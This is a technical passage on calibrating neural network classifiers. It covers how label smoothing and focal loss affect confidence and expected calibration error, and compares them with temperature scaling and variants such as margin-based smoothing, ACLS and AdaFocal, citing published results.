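Training with smoothing minimises the log loss against the new target, −Σ q_k ln p_k. A network that classifies every training example correctly can no longer keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits. If the logits are (4, 2, 0) and the first class is true, doubling them cuts the ordinary log loss from 0.143 to 0.018 but raises the smoothed loss, with α = 0.1, from 0.343 to 0.418. The smoothed loss is lowest, at 0.291, when the probabilities equal the target of 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033.

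Park, Noh and colleagues (2023) explain this in *ACLS* through the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, which is p_k − q_k. With an ordinary target, the derivative for the true class is p − 1, which is always negative, so training keeps raising that logit. With a target of 0.91, training raises the logit when the probability is below 0.91 and lowers it when the probability is above 0.91.

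The best-fitting gap between the true logit and each of the others is therefore finite:

ln(q_true / q_wrong) = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α).

For ten classes and α = 0.1, the best fit to the training examples has a gap of ln 91, or about 4.5, between the correct class's logit and each of the others, which gives a confidence of 0.91. For 1,000 classes and the same α, the gap is about 9.1 and the confidence is about 0.90. The softmax can still return a higher confidence for a new input.

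Smoothing also changes the probabilities of the wrong classes. They all have the same target, so the best fit gives them the same logit. With the logits (4, 2, 0), the second class has a probability of 0.117 and the third 0.016. Both have a target of 0.033, so training lowers the second and raises the third, moving the logits towards (3.33, 0, 0). Temperature scaling with T = 2 would give (2, 1, 0), which keeps the second class more probable than the third.

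### A bias that can offset overconfidence

Suppose a network had unlimited training data and learned the best possible answer to the smoothed targets. If the true probability of class k for some input is π_k, the network would output

p_k = (1 − α)π_k + α/K.

With ten classes and α = 0.1, a true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.73, 1 becomes 0.91, and 0.05 becomes 0.055. Every probability moves towards 1/K. Log loss with smoothed targets is therefore not a proper loss, as Horowitz and Gal (2026) point out in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*. The ideal network would be underconfident, but anyone who knew α could recover the true probabilities by subtracting α/K from its outputs and dividing by 1 − α.

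Real networks are trained on limited data and tend to be overconfident. A hypothetical ten-class network might fit its training set completely, give new images about the same confidence as training images, and classify 85 per cent of the new ones correctly. Without smoothing, its confidence is close to 1 and exceeds its accuracy by 0.15. With α = 0.1, its confidence is about 0.91 and the gap shrinks to 0.06. With α = 0.17 the gap nearly disappears, and with α = 0.3 the network is underconfident by 0.12. These figures are only illustrative, because actual networks are usually less confident on new images than on training images, but they show how the underconfidence that smoothing causes can cancel the overconfidence that comes from limited data.

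The right α depends on how much the network overfits, which nobody knows before training. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021) varied α in *The Devil is in the Margin*, using a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Smoothing strength α | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0373 | 65.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.0317 | 65.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.0653 | 65.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.1205 | 65.4% |
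| 0.3 | 0.1804 | 65.6% |

Smoothing with α = 0.05 lowered the ECE slightly, but α = 0.1 made it much worse than no smoothing. The usual default is 0.1, and the benchmark in *probly* (2026) fixes α at that value. Beyond 0.1, each additional 0.1 of smoothing added about 0.06 to the ECE. The formula for the ideal network predicts nearly the same increase for a classifier that is right 65 per cent of the time, which suggests that the added error is underconfidence. Accuracy hardly changed, so someone who chose α by accuracy could easily miss the worse calibration.

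An engineer can try a new temperature in a fraction of a second, but has to retrain the network to try a new α.

### The calibration results of 2019

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) drew attention to label smoothing's effect on calibration. They compared it with temperature scaling on two image tasks and on English-to-German translation. In translation, the classes are the possible next words or word fragments, and the network sees the correct translation up to that point.

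| Task and network | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| Translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |

Label smoothing removed most of the calibration error on CIFAR-100 and in machine translation. It removed half of the error on ImageNet, where Müller and colleagues had not tuned the smoothing factor α extensively. Temperature scaling reduced the error slightly more on all three tasks.

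In the translation experiments, label smoothing improved the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, but worsened the log loss. Müller and colleagues also tried a range of temperatures on the network trained without smoothing. At every temperature, its log loss was better than the smoothed network's, but its BLEU score was lower. Better calibration therefore explains only part of the gain in translation quality.

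Later results on log loss are mixed. Horowitz and Gal tuned each training method separately on image, text and tabular tasks. In the ten comparisons where they give figures with and without smoothing, smoothing lowered the uncorrected network's log loss in five and raised it in five. The largest improvement was on 20 Newsgroups, where log loss fell from 0.813 to 0.641. Even on the same dataset, CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered log loss for one network and raised it for another.

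### Smaller features

The network's second-to-last layer turns each input into a list of numbers called features. To compute a class's logit, the last layer multiplies each feature by that class's weight for it and adds the results. Halving every feature therefore has roughly the same effect as temperature scaling with T = 2, which halves the logits.

Park, Kim and Lee (2024) found in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* that smoothing shrinks features in this way. On ImageNet, it reduced their average size from 0.62 to 0.29 in a ResNet-50 and from 1.38 to 0.67 in a Swin transformer. The ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.042 in the ResNet and from 0.095 to 0.033 in the Swin. Without smoothing, the Swin was at least as overconfident as the ResNet after the same training. They argue that comparisons between architectures have often overlooked this, because transformers are usually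 trained with softened targets and older convolutional networks often are not.

Combining label smoothing with other methods that soften targets can make a network underconfident. Mixup and CutMix, for example, blend pairs of training images and their labels. A standard set of MobileNetV2 weights trained without any of the three methods had an ECE of 0.028, while a set trained with all three had an ECE of 0.367. The second network was wrong on 28 per cent of images, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.28 of its ECE, and underconfidence must account for at least 0.087. ConvNeXt was also trained with both smoothing and image mixing, which may help explain why it was underconfident on ImageNet.

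### Tight clusters and lost information

Müller and colleagues also plotted the features of images from three classes at a time. Without smoothing, each class formed a broad cluster. With smoothing, the clusters of training images were tight and lay at the corners of an equilateral triangle, because matching the smoothed target requires the same logit for every wrong class. On new images the clusters spread out again, so the network's confidence could still vary.

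One plot showed two similar classes, toy poodles and miniature poodles, and a fish, the tench. Without label smoothing, the poodle images varied in how much they resembled a tench, but smoothing almost erased this variation.

That information matters for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". If the teacher gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.05 for wolf and 0.0001 for lorry, the student can learn that the image is more like a wolf than a lorry, which it could not learn from the label alone. In a test on handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout, another method of reducing overfitting, had an error rate of 0.67 per cent, and its student 0.74 per cent. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59 per cent, but its student had a higher one, 0.91 per cent.

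To measure this loss of information, Müller and colleagues estimated how much information the difference between two logits contains about which of 600 training images produced it. With label smoothing, the estimate fell to slightly more than one bit late in training, which is enough to identify the image's class but little more.

The same loss of information can affect calibration when classes overlap. Chidambaram and Ge's theorem on the limits of temperature scaling assumes that the logits of all classes except the top one are close together. Label smoothing pushes a network towards that state on its training data, so the output may no longer show which alternative class is plausible.

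### Rejecting doubtful predictions

Many users need confidence mainly to decide which predictions to reject or pass to a person, a task called selective classification. The share of predictions they accept is the coverage, and the error rate among the accepted ones is the risk. A good confidence score ranks wrong predictions below correct ones, so that risk falls quickly as coverage falls. Only the ranking matters for this task, so raising every confidence to the thousandth power would ruin calibration without affecting selective classification.

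Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a network that labels each pixel of a street scene on Cityscapes, changing only α between runs. Smoothing slightly reduced the risk at high coverage but increased it as coverage fell, and stronger smoothing did more harm. When error on ImageNet was limited to 1 per cent, every smoothed network had coverage close to zero. In one street scene, the ordinary and smoothed networks both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one did so with high confidence.

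The problem was worse on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10 per cent of the ResNet's predictions, about 9,100 images. The ordinary network made 168 errors among them, including 74 on sketches. The network with α = 0.1 made 470 errors, including 296 on sketches.

They found an effect in the same direction on CIFAR-100, film reviews and two tabular datasets. The effect seemed weaker on the tabular data, where they used very strong smoothing (α = 0.6) and had too few errors to estimate it precisely.

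### Why smoothing disturbs the ranking

Xia and colleagues argue that this harm arises because a network fits some inputs better than others. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would rank its predictions as well as it would without smoothing, because the formula (1 − α)π + α/K preserves the order of the true probabilities.

Their argument compares the derivatives of the two losses. For the top logit, subtracting the ordinary derivative from the smoothed one leaves

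α(1 − P_error) − α/K,

where P_error is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. A positive value means that smoothing pushes the logit down. The term α/K is the same for every logit, so the softmax cancels it. The rest depends on whether the prediction is likely to be right, regardless of how confident the network is.

Suppose a network predicts the labels of two images with a confidence of 0.8 each, but the first prediction has a 90 per cent chance of being right and the second only 30 per cent. With α = 0.1, the remaining downward push from smoothing is 0.09 on the first image's top logit and 0.03 on the second's. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence more on the first image, where high confidence is justified, than on the second, where it isn't.

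The argument covers only the direction of training steps, so it does not prove where training ends. But trained networks do show the predicted pattern. Among new ImageNet images given the same confidence, the ResNet trained with label smoothing had higher top logits when it was wrong than when it was right. The ordinary ResNet's top logits were similar in both cases.

Temperature scaling adjusts right and wrong predictions in the same way. With more than two classes, it can swap some pairs of predictions when they are ranked by confidence, as an earlier example showed, but the user can undo it at any time. Label smoothing changes what the network learns, so the ranking that ordinary training would have produced is no longer available.

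### Repair by logit normalisation

Xia and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance with a method by Cattelan and Silva called logit normalisation. It subtracts the mean from an input's logits and replaces the confidence with the score

max_k z_k / (Σ_j |z_j|^p)^(1/p).

The user chooses the power p that ranks the predictions best on validation data. Xia and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 8.

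Two ten-class predictions can both have a confidence of 0.70 but different top logits. If the other nine classes share the remaining 0.30 equally, the top logit is 2.74 after subtracting the mean. If one of them has 0.29 and the other eight share 0.01, it is 5.15. With p = 4, the scores are about 1.00 and 0.90, so the second prediction now counts as less certain. At the same confidence, a higher top logit lowers the score, and in smoothed networks these higher logits are more common among errors.

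On both ImageNet and Cityscapes, normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones. It barely changed the ordinary networks, whose top logits carried little extra information about errors. The new score helps to decide which predictions to reject, but it is not the probability that a prediction is right.

Another idea is to use a negative α, which would reverse the push on the top logit. With ten classes and α = −0.1, the targets are 1.09 for the true class and −0.01 for each of the others. The loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the probability of any wrong class approaches zero. Xia and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable.

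### Margin-based smoothing

Smoothing can also be seen as adding a penalty to the ordinary log loss. Liu and colleagues showed that this penalty is close to the average distance between the top logit and the others. It always pushes the logits towards being equal, with roughly the same strength however small the distance already is, even though equal logits would carry no information.

Their alternative, margin-based label smoothing, penalises only distances greater than a margin m:

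loss = log loss + λ Σ_k max(0, z_max − z_k − m).

With m = 6, the logits (4, 2, 0) incur no penalty. For (8, 4, 0), only the distance of 8 exceeds the margin, by 2, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2. Within the margin, the wrong classes can keep different logits. A ten-class prediction can reach a confidence of about 0.98 without a penalty when all the wrong classes are equally likely.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, the margin lowered the ECE from 0.052 with ordinary smoothing to 0.028 on photographs of 200 bird species, and from 0.081 to 0.054 on 20 Newsgroups. When a ResNet-50-based network labelled the pixels of everyday photographs, ordinary smoothing raised the ECE from 0.083 to 0.094, while the margin version lowered it to 0.079. These comparisons somewhat favour the margin version, because Liu and colleagues generally tuned m on validation data but kept α at 0.05.

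Horowitz and Gal tuned both methods. The margin version had a lower log loss than ordinary smoothing in all ten comparisons, by between 0.0001 and 0.053.

### Smoothing that adapts to the prediction

Other variants change the amount of smoothing from one prediction to another. Park, Noh and colleagues showed that several calibration losses amount to different rules for adjusting the target. MDCA, for example, lowers the predicted class's target in proportion to p(1 − p). This amount is largest at a confidence of 0.5 and almost zero at 0.99, so MDCA lowers the target very little where overconfidence is most likely. Margin-based smoothing raises the targets of distant wrong classes but does not directly lower the predicted class's target.

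Their own method, ACLS, lowers the predicted class's target when its logit exceeds the smallest one by more than a margin, and raises the targets of classes whose logits are more than a margin below the largest. Both adjustments grow with the distance beyond the margin. The table gives their ECE results for a ResNet-50.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0585 | 0.0373 | 0.0910 |
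| Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | 0.0368 | 0.0163 | 0.0186 |
| Label smoothing | 0.0279 | 0.0317 | 0.0233 |
| MDCA | 0.0686 | 0.0277 | 0.0745 |
| Margin-based smoothing | 0.0116 | 0.0164 | 0.0407 |
| ACLS | 0.0112 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |

ACLS had the lowest ECE on all three datasets, but its advantage over ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on how the bins are chosen. With equal-count bins, the calibration error was 0.0385 for ordinary smoothing, 0.0318 for the margin version and 0.0287 for ACLS. On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing beat the margin version, and temperature scaling beat both without retraining. ACLS can also change a prediction by pushing the top logit below the second-highest, which happened to 0.29 per cent of samples in the last epoch on Tiny-ImageNet.

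Label relaxation, one of the methods in *probly*, accepts a set of target distributions instead of a single one. With α = 0.1, any prediction that gives the true class a probability of at least 0.9 has zero loss. Otherwise, the loss measures the distance to the nearest acceptable distribution, which keeps the predicted proportions among the wrong classes. This limits the incentive for extreme confidence without pushing the wrong classes towards equal probabilities.

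Most of these methods aim to reduce overconfidence, and can worsen calibration if a network is already underconfident. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) address this in *FedLAS* by using the size of an input's features as a sign of the network's confidence and adding a gate that detects both overconfidence and underconfidence. They report lower ECE than recent alternatives on standard and fine-grained image tasks, with no loss of accuracy.

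## Focal loss

Focal loss keeps the ordinary training target, unlike label smoothing, but gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies with confidence. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* to deal with rare objects, not poor calibration. The detectors they studied check up to 100,000 locations in an image, and only a few contain an object. The rest are background, most of it easy to recognise.

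If p is the probability that the network gives to the true class, the loss is

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · ln p,

where γ is the focusing parameter. With γ = 0 this is ordinary log loss. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 has a hundredth of its log loss, while one with p = 0.5 still has a quarter.

Suppose an image has 1,000 background locations with p = 0.9 and one object with p = 0.1. The total log loss is 105 for the background locations and 2.3 for the object, so the object contributes only 2 per cent of the loss. With γ = 2, the totals fall to 1.05 and 1.87, and the object's share rises to 64 per cent. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best for detection.

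### Smaller steps for confident examples

In 2020, Mukhoti and colleagues showed that the same weighting can reduce overconfidence. Focal loss multiplies the derivative of log loss with respect to every logit by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · ln p.

At γ = 3 and p = 0.9, the two terms are 0.0010 and 0.0028, so the gradient is about 0.4 per cent of the log loss gradient.

| Probability of the true class | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
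|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.029 | 0.0038 | 0.00006 |

The factor falls below 1 at p = 0.37 for γ = 1 and at about p = 0.25 for γ = 3. Focal loss therefore takes slightly larger steps than log loss on difficult examples and far smaller steps on confident ones.

Because the factor is the same for every logit, focal loss doesn't push the wrong classes towards equal probabilities as label smoothing does. It also sets no upper limit on confidence, since the loss on a training example keeps falling until p reaches 1. But the loss soon becomes so small that raising p further barely reduces it. For the logits (4, 2, 0), focal loss with γ = 3 is already 0.0003, compared with a log loss of 0.143.

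Mukhoti and colleagues looked for this effect in four ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with log loss and three with focal loss at γ = 1, 2 and 3. At first, the focal-loss networks had larger weights in their last layer than the log-loss network. Between epochs 150 and 250 the order reversed, just as the log-loss network was becoming miscalibrated.

The focal networks also avoided the late rise in test log loss seen with ordinary training. They were less confident on images they classified correctly, and their log loss on misclassified images rose much less. The network with γ = 3 was the best calibrated, followed by those with γ = 2 and γ = 1.

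Stopping ordinary training early did not work as well as using focal loss. When Mukhoti and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best validation ECE, log loss or accuracy, the focal networks had better test accuracy and ECE than the ordinary ones under all three rules. Choosing the ordinary network by ECE improved its calibration but significantly raised its error rate.

### The entropy bound

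Mukhoti and colleagues also explain the improvement through the entropy of the predictions. For γ of at least 1, (1 − p)^γ is never less than 1 − γp. Multiplying both sides by −ln p gives

focal loss ≥ −ln p − γ · (−p ln p).

The true class contributes −p ln p to the prediction's entropy H, so focal loss is also at least log loss minus γH. This lower bound is log loss with a reward for spreading probability across classes.

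The bound is loose, however. For the logits (4, 2, 0) and γ = 3, the first version of the bound is −0.23, while the focal loss is 0.0003. Lowering the focal loss need not lower the bound when the loss is well above it, so the argument makes the entropy effect plausible but does not prove it.

In *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026) proved that the probabilities with the lowest expected focal loss have at least as much entropy as the true probabilities, provided that no class is so rare that focal loss lowers its probability further.

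### Why the best prediction is not the true probability

Focal loss is not a proper loss, because the prediction that minimizes it has more entropy than the true class distribution. Komisarenko and Kull (2024) illustrate this in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* with 100 training cases that have identical features, 80 of them positive. The average log loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.8 for every case. With γ = 2, the average focal loss is 0.213 at a prediction of 0.8 but reaches its minimum of 0.129 at 0.63. Larger values of γ move the minimum closer to 0.5.

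The true probability can still be worked out from the best prediction. Let π_k be the true probability of class k and q_k the predicted one. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one class to another cannot change the expected loss. The loss on class k falls at the rate g(q_k, γ)/q_k as q_k rises, so π_k · g(q_k, γ)/q_k must be equal for all classes. Solving for π_k gives

π_k = [q_k / g(q_k, γ)] / Σ_j [q_j / g(q_j, γ)].

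In the example, the predictions are 0.627 and 0.373. Dividing each by its factor gives 1.754 and 0.437, and 1.754 is 80 per cent of their sum.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved this formula in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*. They also proved that although focal loss distorts the probabilities, it doesn't reduce accuracy if training reaches the minimum. This is because q/g(q, γ) always increases with q, so the class with the highest true probability also gets the highest predicted probability.

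Real networks may not reach the minimum of the expected focal loss, which the formula assumes. Charoenphakdee and colleagues applied the formula to networks trained with focal loss on SVHN, a large set of house-number photographs, and it substantially lowered their ECE. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer images, it raised the ECE of a ResNet-110. That network was already overconfident because it had overfitted its training labels, and the formula raised its confidence further. The formula became less useful as networks grew larger or training data became scarcer.

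In contrast, Shah and colleagues chose a task on which the network could not memorise the labels. They trained it with γ = 1 to decide whether a handwritten digit was a 1, using two coarse features with four possible values each, so the 60,000 images shared only 16 combinations of features. The network's probabilities matched the theoretical minimum to within 0.017.

### Overconfidence with many classes

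Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that when a classifier minimizes focal loss, any confidence between 0.5 and 1 is below the true probability, and two-class predictions are never overconfident. With many classes, a low confidence can be too high.

Suppose one of 1,000 classes has a true probability of 0.081 and the other 999 share the rest equally. With γ = 3, the prediction that minimizes expected focal loss gives the top class 0.100 and lowers each of the others from 0.00092 to 0.00090, even though focal loss is often used to help rare classes.

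According to Shah and colleagues, focal loss lowers large probabilities and raises middling ones, but it can shrink very small ones further. They proved that this shrinking never occurs with two classes, and they found an example with four. For a fixed number of classes, it disappears once γ is large enough. In the 1,000-class example the change is tiny, but it could matter to someone who needs reliable probabilities for very rare outcomes.

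### A proper loss with a hidden final step

Komisarenko and Kull showed that training with focal loss is equivalent to adding a fixed transformation after the softmax and training the result with a proper loss. The transformation is the recovery formula above. For two classes, it turns a prediction q into

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^γ · [(1 − q) − γq ln q] / [q − γ(1 − q) ln(1 − q)]).

With γ = 2, the transformation turns 0.627 into 0.80. The proper loss trains the network to make the transformed probabilities correct. But in use, the network returns the untransformed probabilities, which are less confident. In *Calm Composite Losses*, Bao and Charoenphakdee (2025) proved that several other improper losses become proper with a suitable transformation.

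For two classes, the transformation is almost the same as temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. Komisarenko and Kull searched for the closest temperature at each γ and found that the two corrections then differed by less than 0.001 in probability. The matching temperatures roughly follow

1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85.

For γ = 2 this gives T = 0.36, which turns 0.627 into 0.807. With three classes the relation becomes 1/T ≈ 0.64γ + 0.91, and the fit is much worse, with differences of up to 0.08 at γ = 9. Komisarenko and Kull also state that the transformation never lowers the top probability, but it does in the 1,000-class example.

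They use the comparison to explain why an improper loss can improve calibration. Overfitting can make a network so overconfident that it needs a temperature of 2 to 2.5, while leaving out the transformation has the opposite effect, equivalent to a needed temperature of 0.4 to 0.5. The product of these temperatures is about 1, so the two errors cancel, much as the bias of label smoothing can offset overconfidence.

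A result from Mukhoti and colleagues fits this explanation well. When they trained a network with log loss to sort film reviews into two classes, the best temperature was 1.8. The formula gives a factor of 0.27 for γ = 3, so the best temperature with focal loss should be about 1.8 × 0.27, or 0.49. They found it was 0.5. Focal loss overcorrected because the network was not overconfident enough to need a γ that large.

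### Focal temperature scaling

Since the two corrections differ when there are more than two classes, Komisarenko and Kull combined them. Focal temperature scaling divides the logits by T, applies the softmax and then applies the focal transformation. The engineer chooses T and the transformation's γ together on the calibration set. This γ can differ from the one used in training and can be negative. The method also works on networks trained with log loss.

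They tested it on a ResNet-50, chose the settings with the lowest ECE on the calibration set, and averaged the results over five training runs. The temperatures in the table are for ordinary temperature scaling.

| Data and training loss | Accuracy | Best T | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, focal temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, log loss | 95.0% | 1.72 | 0.0103 | 0.0071 |
| CIFAR-10, γ = 3 | 94.3% | 0.77 | 0.0148 | 0.0093 |
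| CIFAR-10, γ = 7 | 93.1% | 0.44 | 0.0066 | 0.0061 |
| CIFAR-100, log loss | 77.6% | 1.45 | 0.0301 | 0.0213 |
| CIFAR-100, γ = 3 | 77.3% | 0.91 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 |
| CIFAR-100, γ = 7 | 76.3% | 0.65 | 0.0183 | 0.0099 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, log loss | 49.9% | 1.40 | 0.0557 | 0.0366 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, γ = 3 | 51.6% | 0.98 | 0.0221 | 0.0163 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, γ = 7 | 50.9% | 0.85 | 0.0101 | 0.0096 |

The combined method lowered ECE in every row, by between 4 and 46 per cent. When settings were chosen to minimise log loss, log loss barely changed, with a difference of at most 0.02 in either direction across all the trained networks. The extra parameter therefore helps someone who needs calibrated confidence for the predicted class, but there is little sign that it improves the probabilities as a whole.

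### Choosing γ

The fitted temperatures also show that the right γ depends strongly on the task. With γ = 3, the Tiny-ImageNet network needed almost no correction, while the CIFAR-10 network was clearly underconfident.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues varied network size and the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, the γ that gave the lowest ECE was 0 for a ResNet-8, 1 for a ResNet-20 and 2 for a ResNet-110. When they trained the ResNet-110 on a tenth of the images, the best value rose to 3. Larger networks and smaller datasets lead to more overfitting, so focal loss has more overconfidence to cancel. In a further comparison, log loss gave better results than focal loss on most of 30 datasets.

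To avoid searching for γ, Mukhoti and colleagues proposed a schedule that sets it for each example during training. The schedule uses γ = 5 when the true class has a probability below 0.2, and γ = 3 otherwise. They chose these values so that the gradient factor would be above 1 for probabilities up to about 0.25 and below 1 for higher ones.

The schedule differs little from a constant γ = 3. The two are identical for probabilities of 0.2 or more, and at 0.1 the gradient factor is 1.35 for the schedule and 1.29 for the constant. On nine image tasks, their ECEs differed by at most 0.009. On the film reviews, the schedule had an ECE of 0.092 and the constant 0.161. The film review task was also the only one of eleven on which both had a higher ECE than log loss.

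Komisarenko and Kull trained working networks with γ = 7. Compared with log loss, accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100, and rose by 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Mukhoti and colleagues had warned that training would fail with γ of 7 or more, because the gradient nearly vanishes while predictions are still uncertain. At γ = 7 and p = 0.5, the gradient is 0.046 times that of log loss.

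In *A Note on the Stability of the Focal Loss*, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2025) showed that values of γ between 0 and 1 can also make gradient calculations numerically unstable, and proposed a small change to the loss that prevents this. The instability probably arises because the term (1 − p)^(γ−1) in the formula for g grows without limit as p approaches 1 when γ is below 1.

### AdaFocal

Even the best constant γ may not suit every level of confidence. Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022) showed this in *AdaFocal* by sorting a ResNet-50's predictions on CIFAR-10 into 15 equal-count bins. Overall, γ = 4 gave the lowest ECE. In the least confident bin, γ = 4 and γ = 5 worked well, but γ = 3 left the network overconfident. In the middle bin, γ = 3 was about right, and the higher values made the network underconfident. Mukhoti and colleagues' schedule was not the best in every bin either.

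AdaFocal therefore gives each bin its own γ and adjusts it after every epoch, using the average confidence C and accuracy A of the validation images in that bin:

new γ = old γ · exp(C − A).

If confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10, γ rises by about 10.5 per cent. If the gap persisted for ten epochs, γ would grow from 1 to 2.7. γ stops changing when confidence matches accuracy. Each training example uses the γ of the bin that contains the probability of its true class. This works only if training and validation confidence move together. Ghosh and colleagues found that when a higher γ lowered the confidence of training examples in a bin, the confidence of validation images in the same bin also fell.

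Lowering γ to zero only restores log loss, which may still leave the network underconfident. When γ drops below 0.2, AdaFocal therefore switches to the inverse focal loss,

−(1 + p)^γ · ln p,

and from then on raises γ when the network is underconfident. According to *Calibratable Disambiguation Loss for Multi-Instance Partial-Label Learning* (2025), Wang and colleagues proposed the inverse loss. It strengthens the push on confident examples. With γ = 2, the gradient is 3.2 times that of log loss at p = 0.9 and 0.70 times at p = 0.1.

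The next table gives the ECE that Ghosh and colleagues measured with equal-count bins before correcting the outputs. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language network, to sort newsgroup articles by topic.

| Data and network | Log loss | Schedule (γ = 5 or 3) | AdaFocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.0424 | 0.0163 | 0.0066 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.1717 | 0.0564 | 0.0136 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.0781 | 0.0286 | 0.0261 |
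| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.0293 | 0.1677 | 0.0187 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-110 | 0.0128 | 0.1866 | 0.0117 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.0182 | 0.1919 | 0.0150 |
| 20 Newsgroups, BERT | 0.0847 | 0.0863 | 0.0396 |

The schedule helped on the smaller image datasets but hurt badly on ImageNet. Log loss already left the ResNet-50 slightly underconfident there, and the schedule lowered its confidence much further. It also raised the error rates of the three ImageNet networks by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. AdaFocal switched to the inverse loss in most of the ResNet-50's bins. On CIFAR-10 it used focal loss instead, with γ ending near 1 in the most confident bins and near 20 in the least confident ones.

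AdaFocal had the lowest ECE in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce its results, even after corresponding with its developers. Their ResNet-50 networks trained with AdaFocal had an ECE of 0.0180 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0296 on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling, while Ghosh and colleagues had reported 0.0044 and 0.0136. Komisarenko and Kull suspect that small differences in the training settings, such as the weight decay, caused the discrepancy. If so, AdaFocal may need more tuning than its automatic choice of γ suggests.

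### Other ways to weight the examples

Dual focal loss also aims to avoid the underconfidence that focal loss can cause. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) introduced it with the formula

−(1 − p + r)^γ · ln p,

where r is the highest probability among the classes ranked below the true one. For the logits (4, 2, 0) and γ = 3, ordinary focal loss gives the example a weight of 0.0024. The second class has a probability of 0.117, which raises the weight under dual focal loss to 0.0157. Training therefore keeps widening the gap while a rival class is close.

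Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) criticise both losses in *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration*. The weights are meant to concentrate training on the most uncertain examples, but training depends on the gradient, and the weights change as the network learns. With γ = 3, the gradient factor of focal loss is 1.11 at p = 0.01, peaks at 1.29 near p = 0.09 and then falls, so the loss emphasises moderately difficult examples most.

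Their alternative multiplies the gradient of log loss directly by an uncertainty measure that is based on the Brier score and takes all the class probabilities into account. They report better calibration than earlier methods across several datasets and networks.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Roschewitz and colleagues still counted focal loss among the most popular training methods for calibrating image classifiers in 2025, but its benefits vary. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) found that its effect depended heavily on the network's architecture. CoAtNet, which combines convolutions with a transformer, had a significantly higher ECE on all three datasets when trained with focal loss than with the study's own post-training correction. On CIFAR-100-F, a version of CIFAR-100, the network trained with focal loss was worse calibrated than one with no calibration method.

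In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) separated the effect on a language model's overall confidence from the effect on ranking. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions and fine-tuned it on its own answers, repeating this for five rounds. They then measured its confidence on 600 multiple-choice questions, using a temperature fitted before the first round.

Focal loss made the model underconfident, with average confidence 0.132 below accuracy and an ECE of 0.147. Choosing a new temperature without labels lowered the ECE to 0.094, about the same as the 0.090 that ordinary training reached with the same correction.

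However, focal loss improved the ranking of answers by confidence. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 74.2 per cent of the time with focal loss, compared with 70.4 per cent with ordinary training, while accuracy hardly changed. This better separation of right answers from wrong ones was the lasting benefit of focal loss in this experiment. Temperature scaling was still needed to correct the overall level of confidence.

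## Training-time methods before and after temperature scaling

Label smoothing and focal loss lower a network's confidence during training, but temperature scaling can do the same afterwards in a fraction of a second. When labelled data are available for fitting a temperature, retraining with either method is worthwhile only if the resulting network is better than one trained on ordinary log loss after both are scaled.

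### The comparison of 2020

Mukhoti and colleagues trained a network with each loss for 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and measured the test ECE before and after temperature scaling. The table gives both values, with the fitted temperature in brackets. Label smoothing used α = 0.05 and focal loss used γ = 3. SST is the film-review dataset on which focal loss overcorrected.

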